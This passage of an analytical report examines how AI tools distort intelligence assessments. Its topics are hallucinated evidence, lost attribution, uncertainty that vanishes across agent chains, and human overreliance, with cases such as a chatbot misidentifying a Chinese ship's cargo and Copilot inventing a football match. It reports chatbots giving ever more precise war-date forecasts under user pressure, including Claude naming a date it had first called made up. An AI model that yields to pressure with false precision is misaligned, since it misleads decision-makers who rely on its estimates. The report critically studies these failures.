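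Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which gives citations for its answers. The difference could be due to chance, since NotebookLM would do this well about 7% of the time if the tools were equally reliable.

A few answers contained made-up quotations, but most of the errors were subtler. For example, the tools described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated this. They also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view that TikTok was dangerous. ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

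The study measured false and unsupported statements, not probabilities, and its error rates apply to one news topic and the tools of mid-2025. But the loss of attribution matters at least as much in intelligence work. Suppose a tool changes "An informant believes the crates contained missile parts" to "The crates contained missile parts." This removes both the source and the doubt. The analyst can no longer ask how often this informant has been right, and any probability based on the new sentence will probably be too high. Analysts must keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and judgments, a requirement that Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) discusses in its report on AI and analytic standards.

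Checks for invented names and figures would miss many of these errors. The senator did speak about TikTok's dangers, and the informant did mention missile parts. A reviewer has to compare the report with its source on who made each statement, how firmly they made it, and what their words refer to.

Models also invent answers more often when given larger collections of documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, the kind an agency can run on its own computers. With 128,000 tokens of documents, about as much text as a long book, only 5 of the 26 models tested at that length invented answers less than 10% of the time, and the best did so about 3% of the time. A model that can take in a whole case file may therefore still be unreliable at that length.

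*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an analyst's full workflow. It uses tasks from the daily threat research of a large technology company, where analysts first decide which articles deserve attention, then search for related material and draft a report. GPT-4o, o3-mini and two specially trained models caught most of the articles worth pursuing but also let through many that weren't. They also struggled to tell correct information from incorrect. The tests measured accuracy, quality and cost, so they don't show whether a model's confidence would have warned the analysts about the bad items.

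*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a system that monitors X and analyzes geopolitical events in real time without human direction. The evaluation found that the system's design strongly affected the results, and that the system had weaknesses in producing analysis and in handling adversarial content, such as posts meant to mislead. These findings concern the quality of the output rather than its calibration. Deceptive posts can still distort any probability such a system gives, because it can mistake ten accounts repeating one false report for ten independent witnesses.

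Tests like these are still rarer than demonstrations. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, found that researchers often propose systems and describe their output, but that standard benchmarks, tests against deception and evaluations with human analysts are largely missing. In *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the US Air Force's Air University lists as an open research question how to verify that a model meets Directive 203's standards, including the requirement to trace statements to their sources.

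### Structured techniques and invented evidence

Intelligence services have long taught structured analytic techniques to keep analysts from settling on a favored explanation too early. In one of the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the ship, the explanations might be missile parts, ordinary machinery and a decoy. The technique produces a record that others can inspect, but it doesn't produce a percentage unless someone adds probabilities for the evidence.

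In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses help models. They took 988 cases from research papers, accident investigations, financial filings and similar documents, removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses. The models answered directly in one version of the test, and in the other could choose from 12 techniques and apply them in sequence. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts on a sample.

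The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, on a scale where more than 360 points separated the best and worst models. Strong models did not benefit more consistently than weak ones. The extra steps may have lowered ratings partly by cutting promising hypotheses from the list. Zhong and colleagues measured how useful and well supported the hypotheses looked, not which were true or how probable each one was. An agency therefore can't assume that adding a structured technique to its tool will improve the analysis, and it has even less reason to assume that the percentages will improve.

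The person asking can also push a model toward a favored explanation. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) measured how often 14 leading models reached correct conclusions under neutral conditions, and how well they kept to those conclusions when pressed toward a particular answer. The most accurate models were often the most easily swayed. An agency that chooses a model by its accuracy ranking may therefore get one whose conclusion depends heavily on whether a commander asks "What is the ship carrying?" or "What shows that the ship is carrying missile parts?"

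Structured techniques are tempting to automate because trained people usually need a long time to work through them as a group. Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, describes building a team of AI analyst agents as a weekend project and answers the title's question with "Apparently not". Any such team risks weighing some evidence that comes from a model's training data instead of the case file.

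Suppose the files contain nothing about the ship's operator, and an agent adds the line "The operator has carried missile parts before." The agent may have hallucinated this evidence, or the line may be true and come from the model's training data. Even if it is true, the analyst can't trace it to a source or judge how old it is. If the analyst's base rate already reflects the operator's history, the fact will also count twice.

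Training data can determine both the evidence and the probability. *Natural Language Input, Semantic Track Representation, and LLM Inference* (2026) paraphrases a model's response to a cluster of reports about Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers. The reports covered his partial flight training, interest in large aircraft and fuel quantities, visa and link to al-Qaeda. The model gave a 72% probability that Atta planned to use an airliner as a weapon, 15% that he was preparing a different operation and 13% that there was an innocent explanation.

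The three figures add up to 100%, so they pass the coherence test. But as with a test on the 2002 Iraq estimate, they are almost useless for judging the model's foresight, because the outcome was very likely in its training data. According to the response, finding similar partial training among his associates would also raise the 72% to about 91%. That would raise the odds from about 2.6 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the finding would have to be roughly four times as likely if the attack theory were true as if it were false. The response included no basis for this ratio or for the 72%.

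### How doubt disappears along a chain of steps

Many conclusions depend on several inferences, and each one can be reasonable while the conclusion is weak. Suppose the claim that the ship carries missile parts depends on three independent inferences, each 80% likely to be right:

- the ship in a satellite image is the one named in a tip
- the crates on the dock came from a missile factory
- the crates in the image ended up on board with their contents unchanged

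The chance that all three steps are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. On Directive 203's scale, 80% is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely", while 51% is a "roughly even chance". The size of the drop depends on the number of steps and how likely each one is to be right.

| Each step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
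| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |

A tool can easily omit this calculation. The first agent identifies the ship and writes its name without the 80%. The second takes the name as given, works out where the crates came from and writes "crates from the missile factory". The third treats both findings as facts, counts only the uncertainty in its own inference and reports 80%. The final probability is 29 points too high, even though no agent has made up a document or misread an image.

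Multiplying the probabilities also requires that the inferences be independent, or at least that each 80% already assumes the earlier steps were right. If all three inferences come from the same informant, they may all be right or all be wrong. If an analyst knows only that each is 80% likely on its own, the chance that all three are right could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. For the analyst to narrow that range, the tool has to report each inference's source as well as its probability.

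A single rewrite can make a text sound more certain than its source. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite the scientific ones as news. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of all rewrites changed how certain the text sounded, and most models increased the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. In one case, a report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and the paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

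The researchers used another model to judge certainty, after checking it against ratings from 129 people. They measured how certain the wording sounded, not whether the original claims were true or their probabilities calibrated. On medical sentences, the effect grew with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions in the prompt reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. A summarizer, a translator and a drafting agent can each rewrite a report before an analyst sees it.

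Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an agent that barely prefers one answer may pass on exactly the same text as an agent that is nearly sure of it, so the next agent can't rely on the text to recover the doubt. In their experiments, which measured confidence, unlike most tests of agent chains, every model tested was less overconfident when it also received a signal of the previous agent's uncertainty. However, a single score doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the ship's identity or the crates, which call for different checks.

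A related experiment tracked false figures rather than lost probabilities. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to research, analyze, write up and review company finances. They changed 346 figures after the first step, typically by 15% to 40%, and asked GPT-4o to spot suspicious claims at each stage without access to the source documents.

| Stage | Planted errors that GPT-4o detected |
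|---|---|
| Research | 72% |
| Analysis | 60% |
| Written report | 53% |
| After review | 51% |

A wrong cost figure is harder to spot once the analyst agent has turned it into a growth rate and the writer agent has attributed the growth to "supply chain disruptions". The reviewer agent also had no source documents, so it could check only whether the report was internally consistent.

In a second version of the chain, a simple program compared the figures with the correct ones. When it ran after every step and passed corrections on, 16% of the planted errors survived, compared with 58% when it ran only at the end and 61% with no check. Some of that difference came from the test's design, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. Still, the first check caught 75% of the errors and the last only 11%, so it is worth comparing a draft with its sources before other agents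 build on it.

The program could do this because the correct figures were available. An intelligence tool could similarly check a ship's name or a date against the original report. The check would not restore the missing 80% if the first agent had never written it down.

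## Reported cases in military, police and press use

In the spring of 2026, a claim about a ship's cargo went through two rounds of AI processing, and US forces nearly acted on it. This case and a few others show how such errors happen outside the laboratory, although journalists and investigators have had to reconstruct the events from witness accounts and incomplete records.

### The Chinese ship

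According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces, had written the report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst took intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and gave it to a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard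 intelligence report, and circulated it.

Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the material, and they called the operation off.

CNN relied on anonymous sources, and not all of them vouched for every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passages where CNN attributed the main details.

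| Detail | Basis in CNN's report |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | two of the four |
| Military planes were in the air | one of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | one source |

Other outlets lost some of these distinctions when they retold the story. Ynet attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, blames the chatbot for the misidentification in its text but the analyst in its summary line. Human editors evidently make changes similar to those models make when paraphrasing medical and scientific sentences.

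CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it's unclear what "entirely false" means. Officials may have learned what the cargo was and that it was harmless. Or they may have found only that the intelligence did not support the chatbot's conclusion, which would be reason enough to stop even without knowing what the cargo was. CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", suggests that someone had identified it correctly, but nobody boarded the ship to check. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

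CNN also could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. The chatbot drew on classified intercepts, so it probably ran on a government network, but it could still have used a commercial model, as GenAI.mil does. A former senior official said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products.

When CNN published its report, neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific had responded to its questions. The Straits Times reported that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

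### A false finding without a number

No published account of the case mentions a percentage. The analyst's report apparently repeated as fact the false finding that the ship carried the components, so the case is not a documented example of an unfounded probability estimate.

The distinction affects which checks would work. Officials caught the error by comparing the finding with the underlying intelligence. If the report had correctly described the cargo as industrial pumps but added a groundless 90% probability that they were meant for a weapons program, the same comparison would not have revealed a problem.

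A stated probability might not have stopped the operation, because a chatbot that misreads a manifest may also be very confident in the error. The low-cost models that Qian tested on cyberattack reports were overconfident. An officer who saw "90%" beside the claim about nuclear components would have had little reason to doubt it.

A likelihood for each step would have been more useful. To link a manifest to a nuclear weapons program, an analyst has to work out what the listed goods are, whether an intercept mentions the same goods, and whether they have an ordinary commercial use. It would also help to know how rarely ships carry such parts. CNN did not report where the chatbot went wrong. It may have misread a technical term, matched an intercept to the wrong ship, or filled a gap with something from its training data. Each mistake would need a different fix, and it might be possible to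 identify the mistake from the tool's log.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require its systems to be traceable and reliable. But military and intelligence organizations use different tools and safety procedures and share no single standard for verifying AI output, so no common procedure required anyone to check this report. Officials traced it to a chatbot only after it had circulated in a format that made it look like any other intelligence report.

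### Four chatbots and the date of a war

On February 25, 2026, three days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, The Jerusalem Post published an exercise that included stated probabilities. The newspaper asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to name the exact day of a US attack, then pressed them to be more precise. It presented the exercise as a test of how models respond to pressure, not as a prediction.

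| Chatbot | First answer | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | no date | 40–45% for a limited strike, with the highest risk in early to mid-March; then March 7 or 8 |
| Gemini | a list of diplomatic events to watch | between the evenings of March 4 and March 6 |
| Grok | February 28 | February 28 |
| ChatGPT | March 1, with danger through March 6 | March 3 |

Claude first answered that nobody could know the day and that any specific date would be made up. It gave much the same answer when the newspaper pressed it again. It later described several scenarios and gave odds of roughly 40% to 45% to the most likely one, a limited strike on nuclear and military sites followed by a pause and renewed diplomatic pressure. After one more prompt, it named a weekend.

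Claude could consistently decline to name a day and still give a probability for a scenario, since analysts often can't name a date but can say something useful about likelihood. The 40% to 45% estimate is weak because nothing shows how Claude derived it. According to the newspaper, Claude worked from public timelines and assumptions about when forces would be ready, but these could have supported 20% or 70% just as easily.

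The weekend forecast is harder to defend because it is the kind of answer that Claude had first called made up. A narrower forecast should also have a lower probability. If there was a 45% chance of a limited strike between March 1 and March 15, and each day was equally likely, the chance of one on March 7 or 8 was 45% × 2/15, or 6%. The reported answer gave no probability for the weekend, so a reader might well have assumed that the 45% applied to it.

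Gemini's answer also became much more detailed. It labeled the two-day period the "exact window" and included a prediction that the attack would "almost certainly" begin at night, when stealth bombers and cruise missiles are harder to see. In Directive 203, "almost certain" means a probability of 95% to 99%. The tactical reason makes a night attack plausible, but justifying a probability that high would require a record of how often comparable attacks began at night.

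The newspaper observed that the answers became more specific under pressure, although the situation had not become any clearer. A commander can press an analyst in the same way, but the analyst can refuse to be more specific, whereas a chatbot usually produces a more specific answer after a few prompts.

### Why one correct date proves little

The attack began on February 28, the date in Grok's answer, and people online quickly said that Grok had predicted the war. In its follow-up, The Jerusalem Post called the answer a guess that happened to match the date.

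The number of different answers supports that view. Counting first and revised answers, the four chatbots named eight of the fourteen days from February 26 to March 11: February 28, March 1 and every day from March 3 to March 8. An attack on a random day in that period would have had a 57% chance of matching at least one answer. If it had come on March 5, people could have said that Gemini predicted the war.

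On the same assumption, Grok's own chance of naming the right day by luck was 1 in 14, or about 7%. That would be mildly impressive if people had chosen Grok beforehand, but they singled it out because it had been right. Grok gave the same date in a second run, using a test version that reportedly had four AI agents working at once, but both answers were to the same question and so count as a single hit. Correct dates for two unrelated events, each with a 1 in 14 chance, would be much better evidence, because that would happen by luck only about once in 200 attempts.

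The days were not equally likely. On February 19, President Trump had given Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal, which pointed to the first week of March. Talks were due in Geneva on February 26, which made the days just afterward plausible too. A senior US official had also told Reuters that US forces would not all be in place until mid-March. The chatbots relied heavily on such public information, which could be used to defend almost any date in the period.

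Grok also tied its date to the outcome of the Geneva talks. But an Israeli defense official told Reuters that planners had chosen the launch date weeks in advance. If so, the failure of the talks could not have determined the date, though a success might have led to the attack being cancelled. The date was secret, and none of the chatbots had access to the plans.

Those who credited Grok with a prediction also tended to leave out that it had forecast a limited US strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Military Times reports, citing The Washington Post. The total passed 3,000 in the first days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Grok was therefore right about the date, February 28, but badly wrong about the scale, and a government that relied on its forecast would have prepared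 for a much smaller attack.

Claude's 40% to 45% was also for a limited strike, which did not happen. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, because events with a 45% chance fail to happen more often than not. The squared error is 0.16 to 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 for an estimate of 50%, but one forecast can't show whether Claude's probabilities are reliable. The Iran war study by Li and colleagues is much better evidence, despite problems with its scoring.

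The Jerusalem Post argues convincingly that Grok's answer spread so fast because Grok is built into X, where the people most likely to share a screenshot of the prediction already were. Elon Musk owns X, and his company also makes Grok. People had no similar reason to share ChatGPT's answer, which was March 3.

### The football match that never took place

A British police case is much better documented because two official inquiries published their findings. The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. West Midlands Police recommended keeping Maccabi's fans away. On October 16, the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on risks at large events, adopted this recommendation. After strong public criticism, the group asked the police for a written report so that it could reconsider the matter on October 24.

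The police report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of police forces to the home secretary, lists this claim as one of eight inaccuracies. Most of the others exaggerated the disorder around a match between Maccabi and Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

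| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | no such match |
| 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed | 1,200, according to the Dutch police; about 2,000 in the force's own notes |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | one report of an assault on one driver |
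| Several Dutch officers were injured | one officer suffered hearing loss |

After Parliament first asked about the West Ham match, the force took six weeks to explain correctly where it had come from. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, sets out the sequence. On December 1, Chief Constable Craig Guildford blamed "social media scraping" and denied that officers had used AI. On January 6, he said that the force did not use AI and that the information came from a Google search. In a letter dated January 12, he corrected this and acknowledged that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Someone Cooke interviewed called the match "an AI hallucination".

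The committee concluded that the chief constable, Guildford, had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. It had also seen evidence that the officer's use of Copilot was unauthorized. Cooke's inspectors had gathered about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people by the time of the letter. If the police had attached a saved copy of the Copilot search to their report, the question could have been answered in minutes.

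The invented match did not cause the ban, since it first appeared in a report written after the group's decision of October 16. But Copilot may still have influenced that decision, because the committee found that some of the questionable claims about Amsterdam in a police letter of October 10 also came from an AI search, and the group had that letter before it decided. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether each error came from Copilot or from a person. At least one appears to have been human, since Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption".

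### Overstated evidence and the level of risk

The police did not publish a percentage in this case either. They classified the match as high-risk, and both inquiries accepted that the risk was real. The force had received reliable intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. The false claims therefore affected who seemed to be creating the risk more than how much risk there was. Keeping visiting fans away addresses the danger if they attack residents, but if residents are preparing to attack the fans, police could also protect the fans, for example by keeping them apart from everyone else.

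A label such as "high risk" or a figure such as "70% likelihood of disorder" doesn't distinguish between these situations. A tool could give the right probability of disorder for the wrong reason, and a decision based on that reason could still be a mistake.

The Amsterdam claims also show how false details can inflate an estimate even when nobody makes up a number. The police report described several assaults and "several" injured officers, while the Dutch records showed one of each. If an analyst later used the report to estimate the chance of violence in Birmingham, the estimate could be too high even if every calculation were correct.

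Cooke attributed much of the problem to confirmation bias. The police had already formed a view of the fans, and the exaggerated claims fit it. The force's intelligence staff would normally have checked the material, but some of it never passed through them, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Copilot supplied at least one false claim when the force was no longer looking hard for reasons to doubt its conclusion.

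On the day Cooke's letter appeared, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). By the time the committee published its report in February, Guildford was no longer chief constable and the police watchdog was investigating the conduct of the officers involved.

### The school in Minab

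An error in a military operation that uses AI is not necessarily caused by the AI. In late February 2026, at the start of the Iran war, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, killing an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder. Many critics suspected AI because the military was using Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

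Investigators instead found two central failures, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The military had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. An intelligence analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

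*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign also blamed humans. Military Times notes that sources who knew the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence.

Even if Maven did suggest the school as a target, it would have been working from a record that listed the building as a naval facility. A language model with access only to that record could have summarized it accurately and still been wrong about the building. If asked for the probability that the building was military, it might have given a very high figure, because nothing in the record suggested otherwise.

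The age of the record alone should have lowered the estimate. If 1% of the buildings on a target list passed into civilian use each year, about 7% of the classifications would be out of date after seven years, the age of the imagery used for Minab. On a list of 1,000 targets, that would be about 70 buildings. The 1% is invented, but an analyst could estimate the real rate from buildings that the military has rechecked. Old data was also a problem in Syria, where some target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

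More automation might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person for review. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the military's Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The military has an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target, and it isn't clear whether anyone used it for Minab.

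### Why the cases do not show how often this happens

Estimating how often AI tools produce false intelligence requires the number of errors they make and the number of reports they help write, and neither figure is public. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before but gave no count. GenAI.mil had more than two million users in a single week in September. If one in a thousand of them used it to draft one assessment a week, that would be about 100,000 assessments a year. Ten serious errors among them would be a rate of one in 10,000, but if only 1,000 assessments involved AI, the same ten errors would be one in 100.

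The errors that become public are also unrepresentative. The Chinese ship made the news because aircraft were in the air, and the West Ham match did because journalists and Parliament examined the evidence after a controversial decision. An invented detail in a routine report on port traffic would probably go unnoticed. The opposite mistake, in which a chatbot reads a manifest and wrongly concludes that a ship is harmless, would probably go unnoticed too, because nobody would have a reason to reopen the file.

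Unfounded probabilities are even less likely to be discovered. Checking the fixture list is enough to show that a match never took place, but inspecting a ship can't show that a 70% probability of it carrying missile parts was unfounded, because that estimate is consistent with either result. The public record therefore contains false facts and dates that were right by luck, but hardly any unfounded percentages, and this would be true even if tools produced them every day.

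Repetition can make the record look stronger than it is. Ynet, AFP, Slashdot, Schuler and The Maritime Executive all based their versions of the ship story on CNN's reporting, so together they count as one account with anonymous sources. The WMD Commission found the same problem in the daily intelligence reports on Iraq.

The cases also provide no comparison with work done without AI. A tired analyst with no chatbot might have misread the same manifest, and AI tools may have prevented more false alarms than they have caused. The 2002 estimate on Iraq and the missed note about Minab show that people can make such errors without a language model. To find out whether AI makes these errors more common, researchers would have to compare similar reports that analysts wrote with and without AI.

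An agency could measure the rate of false facts with fairly little work by checking a random sample of AI-assisted reports against their sources. If reviewers checked 300 reports thoroughly and found no serious errors, the agency could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such reports contained one. To count groundless probabilities as well, reviewers would have to trace each number to a document, calculation or scored record, and mark it as groundless if there was none, whatever the actual outcome.

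## What happens when analysts and commanders rely on the estimate

An unfounded estimate of 70% does little harm if every reader ignores it. Researchers have studied how much people rely on AI output and what affects that reliance, but mostly with paid volunteers and only occasionally with people who handle intelligence.

### How senior British officials reacted

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest look at real decision-makers. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government, and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials made decisions using assessments supposedly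 based on AI. The researchers had invented the AI's output, and the imaginary system was a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, rather than a chatbot.

The officials questioned this material much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified the cause. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes action. One official knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

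This caution may not hold outside the study. The officials knew that AI had contributed to the assessments, had a technical expert in the room to answer questions, and knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed how the officials behaved. The officials who planned to intercept the Chinese ship had none of these prompts to be careful, because they received the chatbot's finding as a standard intelligence report.

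Participants in the British study generally agreed that a finished assessment would seldom need to say more than that AI had been used, since the analyst writing it is responsible for accounting for the AI's limitations. Hughes and colleagues say the analyst should reduce several measures of a system's errors to two, its accuracy and its consistency over time, and then combine these into a single rating. This rating then influences the choice of estimative words and the confidence rating.

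Simplifying can work for a classifier with measured error rates, but if nobody has scored a language model's answers, the analyst has only the model's own number to simplify.

### What Britain has done since

The study recommended official guidance on how to express AI-related uncertainty, training for analysts and decision-makers, short expert briefings before important decisions, and a formal accreditation program for AI systems. There is little public evidence of progress. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published eleven months later, sets out the British scale of estimative words and the confidence ratings but does not mention AI. Agencies may have issued classified guidance that covers AI.

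The document explains that British analysts use words instead of percentages because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The same objection applies to a chatbot's 72%. An analyst can remove the false precision by changing the 72% to "likely", which covers about 55% to 75% on the British scale. But readers cannot tell from the word alone whether it came from a chatbot's guess or a week of work.

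*Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay for intelligence analysts, states that most analysts receive little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them. Accreditation requires people who can test the systems, and Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) found in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that various factors limit both the supply of such testing services and the demand for them.

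### Long explanations and hedged wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three older models. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ranking the answers by the models' token probabilities put the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

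The researchers then varied the explanations. People were most confident in the answer after reading long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, less confident after short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident when they saw only the answer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A template that requires a paragraph of justification under each likelihood may therefore make readers trust the number more without helping them judge it.

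Hedged wording lowered people's confidence in the answers. They gave the lowest ratings to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ratings to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's token probabilities, people's ratings were closer to the models' real accuracy.

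Yet the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most knew little about the subjects, so a warning that the model might be wrong did not help them find the right answer. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. An analyst who learns that the 70% for the ship is unreliable still doesn't know the right figure, but can ask for more intelligence or advise the commander to wait.

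Hedges may also work differently in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English. But Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more than they did in English, and despite the extra hedging, their overall risk of relying on a wrong answer was 1.5 times as high. German and French showed no significant difference from English for weakly or moderately hedged answers. Allied services that translate one another's reports can't assume that a translated "possibly" prompts the same caution as the original.

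### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Kent's rule about giving no odds without evidence is harder to follow when a tool always gives an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice, which the researchers made almost always wrong. In some versions, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one.

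| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically, and the effect was about the same as when people had to ask for it. Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a 100-point scale. Without money at stake, people with AI access gave right answers less often than those without it (10% vs. 28% of the time) but were more confident on average (76 vs. 30).

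Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, and that AI access would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. When AI was available, money made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but it restored only a few of the "I don't know" answers that AI access had eliminated.

The experiments used deliberately bad advice, so they don't show how often AI misleads people in practice. Film trivia also differs from intelligence work, where analysts have documents to consult and a professional duty to report gaps. But many of the people who accepted a wrong answer would have said they didn't know if they hadn't been given one. A tool with a compulsory likelihood field puts analysts in a similar position, because it always gives them a number.

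### Cadets and the public

Military staff may not behave like these volunteers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were also about 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They usually then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this source had either been extensively tested or was still being tested.

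The cadets changed their answers only about 60% as often as the public. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar in both. The cadets switched more often when the source was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%), whereas the public switched about equally often in both situations. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group.

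Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education helped, though they note that they cannot prove this. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to guessing. People who recognize an aircraft have less reason to change their minds. The public also took the survey earlier, in 2022, and AI had become much more familiar by the time the cadets took it in 2025.

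The cadets' response to the testing information is more encouraging, because a tool could easily carry a label saying that nobody has scored its estimates on questions of this kind. Still, cadets are not yet officers, and they were judging a picture of an aircraft that they could examine themselves, while a commander who reads "70% likely" has no picture to check.

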